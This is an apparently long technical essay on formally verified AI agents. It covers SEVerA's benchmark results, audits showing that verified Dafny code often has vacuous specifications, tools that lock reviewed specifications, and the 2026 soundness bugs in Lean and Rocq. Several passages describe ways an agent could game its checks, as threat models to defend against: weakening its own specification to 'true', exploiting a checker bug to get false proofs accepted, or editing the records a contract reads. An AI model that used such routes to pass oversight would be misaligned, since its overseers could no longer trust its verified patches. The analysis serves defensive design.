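Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on two sets of Dafny programs that need annotations (HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench), on retail and airline customer service (τ²-bench), and on school maths problems that ask for a formula (GSM-Symbolic). They compared it with the plain model and with the best earlier method for each task. For Dafny, the earlier method was an agent from the DafnyBench project. For customer service, it was Agent-C, which checks every tool call against the company's policy before running it. For maths, it was CRANE, which restricts the characters the model can choose so that its answer fits a grammar. They also ran SEVerA without the specifications.

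Each cell gives the success rate, with the share of cases that broke the rules in brackets.

| Task and model | Plain model | Earlier method | SEVerA without specifications | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% (8.1%) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) |
| DafnyBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.7% (10.3%) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| τ²-bench retail, Qwen3-8B | 11.3% (76.3%) | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) |
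| τ²-bench airline, Qwen3-8B | 13.2% (68.4%) | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) |
| GSM-Symbolic, Qwen3-8B | 38.3% (10.6%) | 44.7% (2.1%) | not reported | 66.0% (0%) |

On the Dafny tasks, a success counts only if the agent left the program unchanged. Without that condition, plain Claude's success rate on HumanEvalDafny would have been 76.8% instead of 73.7%.

Some of the test sets are small. The airline set has 38 conversations, so SEVerA's 52.6% is 20 successes, compared with 15 for Agent-C. Banerjee and colleagues emphasise that SEVerA with the small Qwen3-8B model also beat Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 47.3% in an earlier paper. That gap is only about two conversations. On GSM-Symbolic, SEVerA solved 31 of 47 problems and CRANE solved 21.

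Agent-C also had no violations on τ²-bench, and SEVerA uses Agent-C's checker in its contracts. The run-time check was therefore enough to enforce the policy, and SEVerA's advantage was that its agents solved more of the customers' problems. The planner had written separate guarded calls for common failures. One detects when the model keeps repeating a tool call and prompts it to try something else. Another identifies a missing step, such as looking up a reservation before trying to cancel it.

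Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the specifications improve agents by ruling out shortcuts. The comparison with the version without specifications supports this, but feedback after a failed check also matters a great deal. When they removed the feedback and just let the model try again, success on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0% to 88.8%, only slightly above the earlier method's 86.9%.

The fourth kind of task was recovering 35 formulas at two noise levels. PySR, which evolves formulas by trial and error, broke the known bounds in 62.9% of cases. LLM-SR, which has a language model write the formulas, broke them in 31.4% or 34.3%, depending on the noise. SEVerA found a verified formula for 33 of the 35 and returned nothing for the other two. Its formulas were also more accurate in the cases where the other methods kept to the bounds. At the lower noise level, its average error was 0.020,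 compared with 0.158 for LLM-SR.

SEVerA took 18.2 seconds per program on HumanEvalDafny and used about 5,000 tokens, compared with 9.8 seconds and 1,500 tokens for plain Claude. On τ²-bench it was slightly faster than Agent-C.

Only the GSM-Symbolic experiment involved retraining a language model. Claude's weights aren't available, and Banerjee and colleagues considered training on the long τ²-bench conversations too expensive. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised the success rate from 53.2% to 66.0%, a gain of only six problems out of 47. Rewarding only correct answers gave 61.7%, and rewarding only outputs that passed the contract gave 55.3%. The proof doesn't depend on this experiment, but there is no other evidence here of how retraining affects a language model's usefulness inside a guard.

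### When every answer is the fallback

If a retraining run goes wrong and the refund model outputs only nonsense, every action fails the check, so every customer gets a refusal. The agent still complies with its specification, but it is useless.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often their agents used the fallback and how well an agent would perform using only the fallback.

| Task | Cases that ended in the fallback | Success with the fallback alone |
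|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 7.9% | 29.3% |
| τ²-bench retail | 15.6% | 5.2% |
| τ²-bench airline | 21.6% | 5.4% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The fallback does relatively well on DafnyBench because some of the programs already verify without extra annotations. On τ²-bench, it transfers the customer to a human, so more than a fifth of the airline conversations ended in a transfer. An airline might accept this, but it would have to pay staff to take those customers.

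Extra attempts don't help much if the model keeps making the same mistake. Plain Claude altered 8.1% of the HumanEvalDafny programs in a single attempt. If failures were independent, five attempts would all fail on only three or four programs in a million. But without feedback, SEVerA's agent resorted to the fallback on 9.1% of programs, probably because the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same programs. Feedback reduced this to 5.1%.

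A low fallback rate doesn't show that the agent is useful either, because a model that has learned to propose `Refuse` every time passes the check on its first attempt and never triggers the fallback. After retraining, the owner doesn't have to redo the proof but does have to measure success on real tasks again.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, there is a verified program that earns at least as much reward as the plain model. The program returns the model's output if that output complies and the fallback otherwise. This can't lower the reward if every compliant output scores higher than every violation. That condition may fail in practice. For example, if the reward is a customer's rating, an improper refund will probably score higher than a polite refusal. The theorem also shows only that such a program exists, so the planner may not find it.

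### What a contract can require

The program must check the contract every time it calls the model, which limits what the contract can require. "The refund is no more than the customer paid" is easy to check because it compares two numbers. "This code gives the right answer for every input" would require a new proof for each output. The March version allowed contracts with "for every" and passed them to a solver with a time limit. If the solver didn't finish, the program rejected the output, which was safe but could discard correct answers. The October version allows only contracts that the program can evaluate directly on the values it has.

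A contract can still call a complex tool, such as a parser or even a verifier, but a fallback must be able to satisfy the same contract. If the contract for the Dafny task required the output to verify, the fallback would have to prove every program without a model's help. Banerjee and colleagues therefore reward successful verification and require only that the agent leave the program unchanged.

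Some situations have no good fallback. In the airline tasks, under the planner's instructions, the model changes a basic economy ticket by cancelling the reservation and then booking a new one. If the model cancels the old reservation and then can't produce a compliant booking, the agent transfers the customer to a human. Dafny accepts as an axiom that the policy allows this at any point, but the customer has no flight until somebody helps. An owner could reduce this risk by requiring the agent to propose both steps together. SEVerA's τ²-bench agents already return a list of tool calls, and the checker evaluates each call in light of the earlier ones. For the refund agent, such a check would catch two $80 refunds on the same $80 order, each of which would be allowed on its own.

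People also have to write the overall specification, and a violation rate of 0% means only that the agent never broke the rules they wrote down. On GSM-Symbolic, the specification requires a formula that the parser can read. The formula `0` satisfies it, and SEVerA got 16 of the 47 problems wrong without any violations. The contracts that the planner writes for individual calls need less trust, because Dafny can't prove the program if a contract is too weak to support the overall specification.

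SEVerA's specifications also don't cover the resources an agent uses. Each guarded call makes at most five attempts and each program eventually stops, but nothing limits the total number of tokens or the cost. Banerjee and colleagues suggest adding such limits to the contracts in future work. Until then, an owner would need a separate budget that the agent program can't change. The owner would also need to keep the agent from changing the data that a contract relies on. The refund check reads `order.days` from the shop's records, so an agent that can edit those records could make a 45-day-old order look new and pass the check.

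## Audits of verified code: proofs that pass and specifications that say too little

SEVerA's guarantee covers only the rules in its specification. If a specification leaves out a rule, a small patch can cause a serious regression. For example, IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny, carried out each client request exactly once, even if the client sent it again, but its specification didn't require this. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes how researchers switched off the handling of repeated requests with a small patch, and the patched system still passed verification. In a payment tool, the same fault could charge a customer twice.

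People wrote IronFleet's specification. Language models now write many specifications themselves, and several audits from 2026 measured how much those specifications leave out.

### Three questions about an accepted proof

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "percent verified" figure mixes up three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the proof?
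2. Does the proof refer to the intended specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose a separate file defines a condition called `MaxCorrect`, which requires the result to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger. If the method has no `ensures` line that mentions `MaxCorrect`, Dafny never checks the method against it. Dafny still checks that the method finishes and doesn't read past the end of the list, but a method that always returns 0 passes both checks, so Dafny accepts it.

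Now suppose the method does mention `MaxCorrect`, but the definition is too weak:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Any non-negative number satisfies this condition, so the proof is valid even though the method returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7]. The proof also refers to the intended specification, so only the last question exposes the fault.

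A program can easily check for the missing reference. Vempaty and colleagues wrote one that accepts a method only if at least one `ensures` line names something defined in the specification file. It takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, but it looks only at names. It therefore accepts a condition defined as `true` and rejects `ensures r == 2 * x`, even though that is a complete specification for a method that doubles a number. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty.

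### A high acceptance rate with little to prove

To see how often proofs lack such a reference, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a pipeline that Yue Chen Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula published in 2025. In that pipeline, a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of coding tasks. The last two rows are shares of the accepted programs.

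| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| The program had any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| A postcondition referred to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Much of this gap arose because the prompt never asked for postconditions. Its example was a method without any, followed by a list of expected results. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. For most programs, Dafny therefore proved that the code finishes and avoids errors such as reading outside a list, but not that the answers are right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report verification results, not the pipeline. The 1.9% is also weak evidence of how well the model would write specifications if asked.

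On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the standard tests and 77.4% passed a stricter set. Dafny had verified 1,625 programs, but only 1,270 passed the stricter tests, so at least 355 verified programs failed them.

The acceptance loop for self-patches prevents the simplest version of this problem because the gate attaches its own stored postconditions to the new code. The gate can't do this for a component the agent has just invented, which has no stored specification yet. If an updater reports such a component as "verified", that could mean only that the component won't crash.

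### Proofs with a specification that still fail tests

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own pipeline, VCG, in which separate agents write the specification, the code and the proof. VCG rejects any component whose proof doesn't refer to its specification. Dafny's compiler then translates the finished program into Rust. On MBPP-Rust, a set of simple programming tasks, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

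A weak specification is one possible cause, as with the method that returns 0. The translation into Rust could also have introduced a fault, the test or the code that feeds test data into the program could be wrong, or the program could have run out of time. Vempaty and colleagues didn't separate these causes, so the two percentages only indirectly measure how many specifications were inadequate.

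### Testing a specification with wrong answers

A more direct test is to check whether the specification rejects a wrong answer, as LeetProof does with its own draft specifications. VeriContest's Post2Exe tool translates a postcondition into an ordinary program and runs it on outputs already known to be correct or wrong. Xie and colleagues generated the wrong outputs, a median of 2,610 per problem, by running deliberately broken versions of each solution and by altering correct outputs directly.

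In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number isn't there. The original postcondition did not require each position to be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions like this, even though human experts had already reviewed the specifications.

Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full evaluation, which includes Post2Exe and a check on preconditions, to 1,316 VCG programs that had already passed verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed. Most of the others probably had working code but a specification that was too loose or too strict. A loose specification does little harm if nobody will change the program again, but it is riskier for an agent that keeps patching its own code, because nothing stops the next patch from breaking correct behaviour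 that the specification doesn't require.

Post2Exe could translate only 85% of VeriContest's postconditions. People had to review those that can't be run as programs, such as a condition about every integer. The method also needs correct outputs to start from. A self-patching agent can often get outputs from the installed version of a component, but they may reflect the fault that the agent is trying to fix.

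Deliberately faulty programs can also test a specification without any translation. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the verifier again with the same specification. If the changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) presents such a tool, with 40 kinds of change, and tests it on 794 Dafny programs. A manual check of some of the changed programs that still verified found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

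The manual check is necessary because a change may not affect what the program does. Silva and colleagues automated it by also searching for an input on which the original and changed programs return different results. One method in their data should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only a result of at least 0. Their tool, DafnyCert, replaced the entire method with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. Anyone can confirm this by running Dafny on the two programs, without trusting DafnyCert.

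DafnyCert can also prove that a specification leaves no such freedom. It calls the method twice with the same input and has Dafny try to prove that the outputs are equal. Dafny uses only the contract to determine what each call can return, so the proof succeeds only if the contract allows only one output for each input.

These checks exposed many wrong labels in VeriEquivBench, a benchmark for which a language model had written one specification labelled strong and one labelled weak for each problem. Among files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak, including the one for the ladder method.

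A specification that allows only one output can still be the wrong one. `result == 0` would pass DafnyCert's test for strength but would be useless for finding the largest number in a list. Conversely, a specification may allow several outputs on purpose, as when a route planner may return any route under a certain length. The spending guard's contract also allows more than one output, since it lets the guard refuse any charge, and only the owner can say whether that was intended. The search for faulty programs can also miss weaknesses, and it automatically found 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications in the data. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of postconditions, therefore treats this kind of test as a stand-in for completeness, not a definitive measure.

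### Keeping a human review up to date

Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with what the owner wanted. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people do this for Lean. A reviewer can remove an assumption from a theorem and see whether the proof still works, or have the tool search for a counterexample. On 1,527 statements that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, the tool's warnings were right 88–96% of the time, depending on how strictly the researchers counted, but the tool caught only 5–8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the ones it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which a reviewer can notice only by reading the plain-language version too.

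Even a careful review can go out of date without any change to the text that the reviewer read. Che and colleagues give the example of a function `clamp lo hi x`, which moves the number *x* into the range from *lo* to *hi*. An agent rewrites it:

```
old:  max lo (min hi x)
new:  min hi (max lo x)
```

The two versions agree whenever *lo* ≤ *hi*, but differ if someone passes the limits in the wrong order. For example, `clamp 5 0 7` used to return 5 and now returns 0. All the proofs in the file still pass, and no theorem's text has changed, but every theorem about `clamp` is now about a different function.

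To detect this, ProofPatch stores a fingerprint of each reviewed statement, in the form that Lean's kernel checks, and of every project definition it depends on. If any fingerprint changes, ProofPatch sends the statement back to the reviewer, unless the kernel confirms that the old and new versions are equal by definition. A reviewer can also lock a statement or definition, and ProofPatch then blocks any patch that changes it. In the example, the lock on `clamp` blocks the patch, and ProofPatch reopens six of the seven recorded reviews. Some of those six are reviews of theorems that never mention `clamp` but use another function that calls it.

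Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of successive versions of files from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, treating all 12,898 theorems in them as already reviewed. ProofPatch reopened 118 reviews. A tool that compared only the text of each theorem would have reopened 94, 54 of them unnecessarily, and missed 78 of the 118. Reopening every review in a changed file would have missed nothing, but it would have reopened all 12,898. ProofPatch also missed nothing, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Che and colleagues counted as relevant exactly the kind of change that it is designed to detect.

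The researchers also ran a language model, Qwen3.5-122B, 344 times on proof tasks under these locks. ProofPatch accepted no file with a changed locked statement or a missing proof. In 200 of the runs, they asked the model to prove a locked statement that they had altered, usually to make it false. The model mostly gave up or returned code that didn't compile, and ProofPatch had to refuse only 13 files. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a more determined agent would behave. A better reason for confidence is that the comparison is mechanical and works the same way whatever the agent is trying to do.

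### Who may change the specification

An agent that can edit its own specification can pass any check by replacing the specification with `true`. It can also weaken the specification by accident while trying to get a proof to work. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models adding annotations to C programs preserved the meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases. If an agent changed the meaning in 8% of its patches and nobody checked, 50 patches would leave about four altered specifications.

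This is why Eisenach and colleagues want someone other than the agent to hold L3M's specification. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes one way to do this. Claude drafts a contract from a published algorithm, and a person reviews it. After approval, a lock covers the contract and every definition it depends on, including those in libraries. Claude then writes the proof, and a separate tool rejects any edit to the contract unless the user explicitly confirms it. Claude produced complete proofs for 37 algorithms this way, some of them very difficult.

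The lock also protects any mistakes in what the person approved. Wesselink and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may miss an error that undermines the whole verification. People may also review less as agents improve. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, one of the harder algorithms, the human only chose the problem and monitored progress, while Claude developed both the contract and the proof.

Letting a second language model approve specifications would save time but be risky. In the tests by Che and colleagues, a model judge caught 87.2% of the unfaithful statements, so an agent that kept rewording and resubmitting a bad specification could eventually get one approved. A model could still screen proposals before a person sees them if the updater limits how many attempts the agent gets.

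A verifier can prove that a new specification is at least as strong as the old one, which makes the person's job easier. But the owner should probably approve these changes too, because a specification for the updater that permits no further patches would be stronger than the old one and would block every future repair.

### Repairs that need a new specification

Suppose a payment service is slow to answer, so the agent's payment tool sends the request again and the customer pays twice. If the specification says nothing about repeated requests, the agent can add a check for them and the verifier will accept the patch. But the verifier would also accept a later patch that removed the check, as in IronFleet. To make the repair last, the owner has to add a requirement to the specification that each request leads to at most one payment.

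An agent can draft the new requirement, and some of the checking takes little effort. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark of verified Python repairs discussed earlier, required every specification to reject the original faulty code and accept the repaired version. If the faulty payment tool still verifies under the new requirement, the requirement doesn't describe the fault. *SWE-Proof* also made small changes to the repaired code and required most of the changed versions to fail.

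The specifications that agents draft are still unreliable. Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the benchmark's 500 issues. When it had to write its own specification first, it fixed between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verifier. When the researchers gave it a correct specification, it fixed 95.1% on average. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the fix rate was still about 7 percentage points higher than in runs where the agent received only that information.

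Only 56% of the specifications Claude wrote passed an audit by other language models. By far the most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour the repair required. A reviewer then has to notice that a function is missing from the specification, which is harder than finding a mistake in what is written.

Preconditions and postconditions can't specify some changes. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger tasks, 22 had no effect that these conditions could describe. Most of the 22 only renamed or moved code, and the rest changed things like internal data structures or side effects. For such patches, an updater has to rely on tests and review.

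Reviews also have to be repeated. ProofPatch reopens every review in a file and fails every lock whenever the project moves to a new version of Lean, even if the new version only fixes a bug. An owner could reread ten reviewed statements in an afternoon, but with thousands would be tempted to approve them without reading.

In the payment example, the agent can install its repair while it waits for the owner, because the old specification allows the extra check. The updater could then refuse further patches to the payment tool until the owner has decided on the new requirement. Other repairs conflict with the old specification, so the agent can't install them. Suppose the specification of an undo log requires it to restore every deleted file exactly, and the owner discovers that the log has been keeping deleted passwords. Any code that erases those passwords violates the requirement, so the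 verifier will reject it. The passwords stay in the log until the owner chooses between keeping a complete undo and erasing them.

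## The Lean and Rocq faults of 2026: errors in the checker and beneath it

Even a complete specification gives no protection if the checker accepts a false proof. Soundness bugs are rare in proof assistants, and people seldom find them by accident. In 2026, people began to find them with the help of AI systems. Between March and September, faults were found in two major proof assistants, Rocq and Lean, and in the software Lean runs on.

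### Why one false proof is enough

A soundness bug exposes every component that relies on the checker, while a weak specification exposes only one. If the checker accepts proofs of both *A* and not-*A*, any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

1. Since *A* holds, "*A* or *B*" also holds, whatever *B* is.
2. Since not-*A* holds too, *B* must be the true half.

*B* can be any statement, including "this guard never lets `spent` exceed 10,000". An agent that can get one contradiction past the checker can therefore attach an accepted proof to any patch. The rest of the acceptance loop, working as designed, then installs the patch.

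People who use AI provers depend heavily on the checker because they don't read the proofs. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used two AI provers to verify cryptographic code in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They argued in May that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. That holds only if the kernel is sound, and the kernel had needed two emergency fixes by the end of July.

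The logic behind the kernel is a less likely source of trouble. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a proved safety statement, such as "no run of this program ever exceeds the limit", is true as long as the logic is consistent. If the statement were false, some run would exceed the limit, and the steps of that run could be written out as a proof that the statement is false. The logic would then prove both the statement and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. The Lean faults described below were mistakes in programs that implement the logic or support it.

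### How the faults came to light

In March, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven faults in Rocq, the proof assistant that Spiwack used for his logic solver.

The summer's first Lean fix came on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the kernel failed to reject undefined variables in one kind of declaration. According to the Lean Language Reference, only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such code already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. The fault didn't affect comparator, which rechecks an exported proof outside the sandbox.

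The next fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, claims that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean and a week-old version of Nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted the disproof.

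On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The Lean developers fixed the fault one hour after the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When a data type is defined in terms of other data types, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, and some arguments dropped out of it before the kernel had checked them. Lean's front end normally catches such arguments, but a program can bypass it by sending a definition straight to the kernel. This time the Lean Language Reference warned that the attack worked even against comparator.

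Nanoda did check those arguments, but it accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before the Lean report. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the Nanoda bug report.

More fixes followed in August. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list three more soundness faults and one possible one. One of the three would also have got past comparator. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), released on 21 August, describe two more in the kernel. In one, the kernel stored and combined its earlier results about which expressions were equal, so a later result could depend on the order of the checks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported this fault using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different false proofs from it.

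In the other case, a routine that tests whether something is a proposition returned "no" when it should have reported an error. The developers repaired it but missed a copy of the old routine elsewhere in the kernel, so they had to make a second repair.

Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, added defensive checks and fixed three soundness faults found with AI adversarial testing. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* includes the fault that led to two false proofs among these three, so the fixes overlap with those made in August.

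### Faults beneath and around the kernel

The kernel depends on other software, which has its own faults. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free objects no longer in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this count could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory, and an attacker could use that to prove False. Lean also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and old versions of GMP can give wrong results in rare cases. The August release fixed the counter, required a newer GMP and limited the size of the numbers the kernel handles.

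The software that reports the kernel's result can also be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 where the proof-search command `apply?` could report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. An updater that relied on such a message would have installed unproved code, even if the kernel itself was sound.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiler. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, which is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation. For an extreme input, the logical definition of a string-slicing function gave an empty string, while the compiled version gave the original string. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines.

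The kernel wasn't at fault, and the trick was detectable because a proof that trusts compiled code depends on an extra axiom, which appears when Lean lists the proof's axioms. L3M allows no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, so it would reject such a proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report, but correcting the disagreement itself took five days.

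Faults in the runtime also affect proved programs while they run. lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Its main theorem covers any data under one gigabyte:

```
decompress (compress data) = data
```

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a Claude agent searched for bugs in the lean-zip library. The agent worked on a copy without the theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't stop looking because it believed the code was correct. It ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other programs, for about 19 hours. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, including the parts without proofs.

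It did find two other faults. One was in the code that reads archive files, which had no theorems. This code tried to reserve as much memory as the file's header specified, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The main theorem couldn't have prevented this because it concerns files that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas an attacker writes the header by hand.

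The other fault was in the Lean runtime. When a program creates a byte array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own use. If the request was close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around, as in the 32-bit version of the spending guard. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes, and the program could write far beyond them. Every Lean program that creates byte arrays uses this routine, so a harness written in Lean, such as L3M, could have this fault even if all its theorems were true.

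### What a second checker adds

The claim that a kernel never accepts an invalid proof is itself a safety claim about a program. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* gives three ways to support it: recheck the proof with an independent verifier, prove the kernel correct in another theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to check.

A simple proof format makes the first of these easier. Lean can export a finished proof as plain data, so comparator can recheck it without running any of the agent's code. This stops attacks like the one fixed on 22 July. Rechecking doesn't help when the invalid step is in the exported proof and the same kernel checks it again, as happened with the Collatz disproof. Comparator could also have faults. According to its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, nobody had independently tested how well it resists malicious input.

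A different kernel catches more, as Nanoda's results show:

| Fault in Lean | Result with Nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments (Collatz) | An outdated version accepted the false proof because of a separate bug |
| Stored answers about equality | Rejected both false proofs |
| Faulty test for propositions | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing reference count | Not affected |

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a sceptical essay on automated mathematics, attributes Nanoda's failure on Collatz to blind spots it shares with Lean. But according to the developers, the two bugs were unrelated. The faulty test for propositions is better evidence for the essay's point, because both checkers accepted the same false proof.

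*Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a third checker, written in Lean itself. It copies the original kernel's treatment of data types, so it also had the Collatz fault. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the original. Lean4Lean also runs on Lean's runtime, so the overflowing counter probably affected it. But Lean's developers believe it didn't have the faulty test for propositions, the one case in the table where a current version of Nanoda would accept the false proof. If they are right, an updater that required up-to-date versions of all three checkers to agree would have rejected every false proof in the table.

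In February, Breitner (2026) listed only five checkers for Lean and considered three complete: the official kernel, lean4lean and Nanoda. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept. Its tests are good for checking whether a known fault has returned, but they can't cover mistakes nobody has thought of.

An owner who uses several checkers also has to forbid proofs that trust compiled code. The Lean Language Reference notes that external checkers can't verify these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Forbidding them makes some proofs slower to check or impractical.

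Dafny and Verus normally report only that the solver found no violation, so there is no proof for a second program to check. The owner has to trust the translation into formulas and the whole solver, which is far larger than Lean's kernel.

### Proving the checker correct

People have built proof checkers that are themselves proved correct. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) explains the proof for one called Milawa, which has a kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp and runs on a verified Lisp system of about 7,000 machine instructions. The proof starts from what statements in Milawa's logic mean, then shows that the inference rules are sound, that the Lisp code follows those rules, and that the machine code runs the Lisp program correctly. A missing check in the kernel or a memory error in the runtime would break one of these steps. Candle applies the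 same approach to the proof assistant HOL Light.

That proof has to be checked too. Another proof assistant, HOL4, checked Milawa's, so a bug in HOL4 could in principle have hidden a bug in Milawa. But an agent that submits patches to Milawa can't choose what HOL4 checks, because HOL4 has already finished checking. The agent would need to find a fault that HOL4 had missed by accident, which is much harder than attacking a checker directly.

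*The Industrialization of Noise* argues that such efforts only move the problem, because one must still trust other components, such as the compiler and the operating system. It draws on Ken Thompson's argument that a compiler can secretly add a back door to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without leaving any sign in their source code. Some trust always remains, but a proof that reaches the machine code removes the need to trust the compiler. A smaller trusted base also gives an agent less to attack.

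The full Lean kernel has no comparable proof yet, although the Lean4Lean project is working towards one. The limits behind Löb's theorem apply here too, so a proof that Lean's logic is sound has to assume something that that logic can't prove.

### Rare accidents or a matter of search

There are reasons not to be too alarmed by these events. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so Lean isn't unusual. Exploiting the Collatz fault required a program that bypassed Lean's front end, which an ordinary user has no reason to write. The developers fixed the fault within an hour of the report.

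Lean's developers fixed at least seven soundness faults between 22 July and 21 August, not counting those in the runtime and GMP. The mathematician Terence Tao called it the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". *Lean4Lean* had explained two years earlier that ordinary testing misses such bugs because they usually occur in cases the developer never considered. A capable model can read the kernel's code and look for those cases. Joachim Breitner suggested that the Lean and Nanoda bugs surfaced at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

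How much a soundness bug matters depends on who submits the proofs. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true gains nothing from such a bug and will probably never encounter one, but an agent whose patches need the checker's approval can benefit from finding one and can keep searching until its budget runs out.

It is unclear whether models will cheat by exploiting soundness bugs without being asked. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two people bet on whether they will. One of them, Max, expects so because reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat, and proofs are an attractive source of training rewards. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its researchers found all their Lean bugs deliberately. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends the strictest available checks when a model earns rewards for proofs.

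Repairing the checker quickly limits the damage but doesn't undo it. The Collatz disproof was public for three days before the fix, and a patch that exploited the same bug would have stayed installed afterwards. The updater therefore has to recheck every installed proof with the repaired checker. It should also take checker updates from the owner, because an agent that could postpone them could keep using a fault already fixed elsewhere.

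### When the agent patches its own checker or compiler

These faults show that the condition given earlier for replacing a checker is too weak. It requires that the new checker prove no claim that the old one can't. But an old checker with a soundness bug accepts some proof of every claim, so any replacement meets the condition, even one that accepts every file it receives, and the agent could prove this without cheating.

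A stricter condition compares the checkers on each proof:

```
for every proof p and claim φ:
  if the new checker accepts p as a proof of φ,
  then the old checker accepts p as a proof of φ
```

A repair that only adds a missing check passes this test, while a checker that accepts everything fails it, because even a faulty old checker rejects most invalid proofs. The agent could still use the old checker's bug to fake a proof that the condition holds, so it is safer to make the condition true by construction. The updater keeps the old checker and runs the agent's new check after it, in a separate process, and a patch needs approval from both. A bad addition can then, at worst, reject good patches or slow everything down.

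This arrangement lets an agent help repair its checker but not replace it with a faster one. A replacement would still need approval from independent checkers and probably human review.

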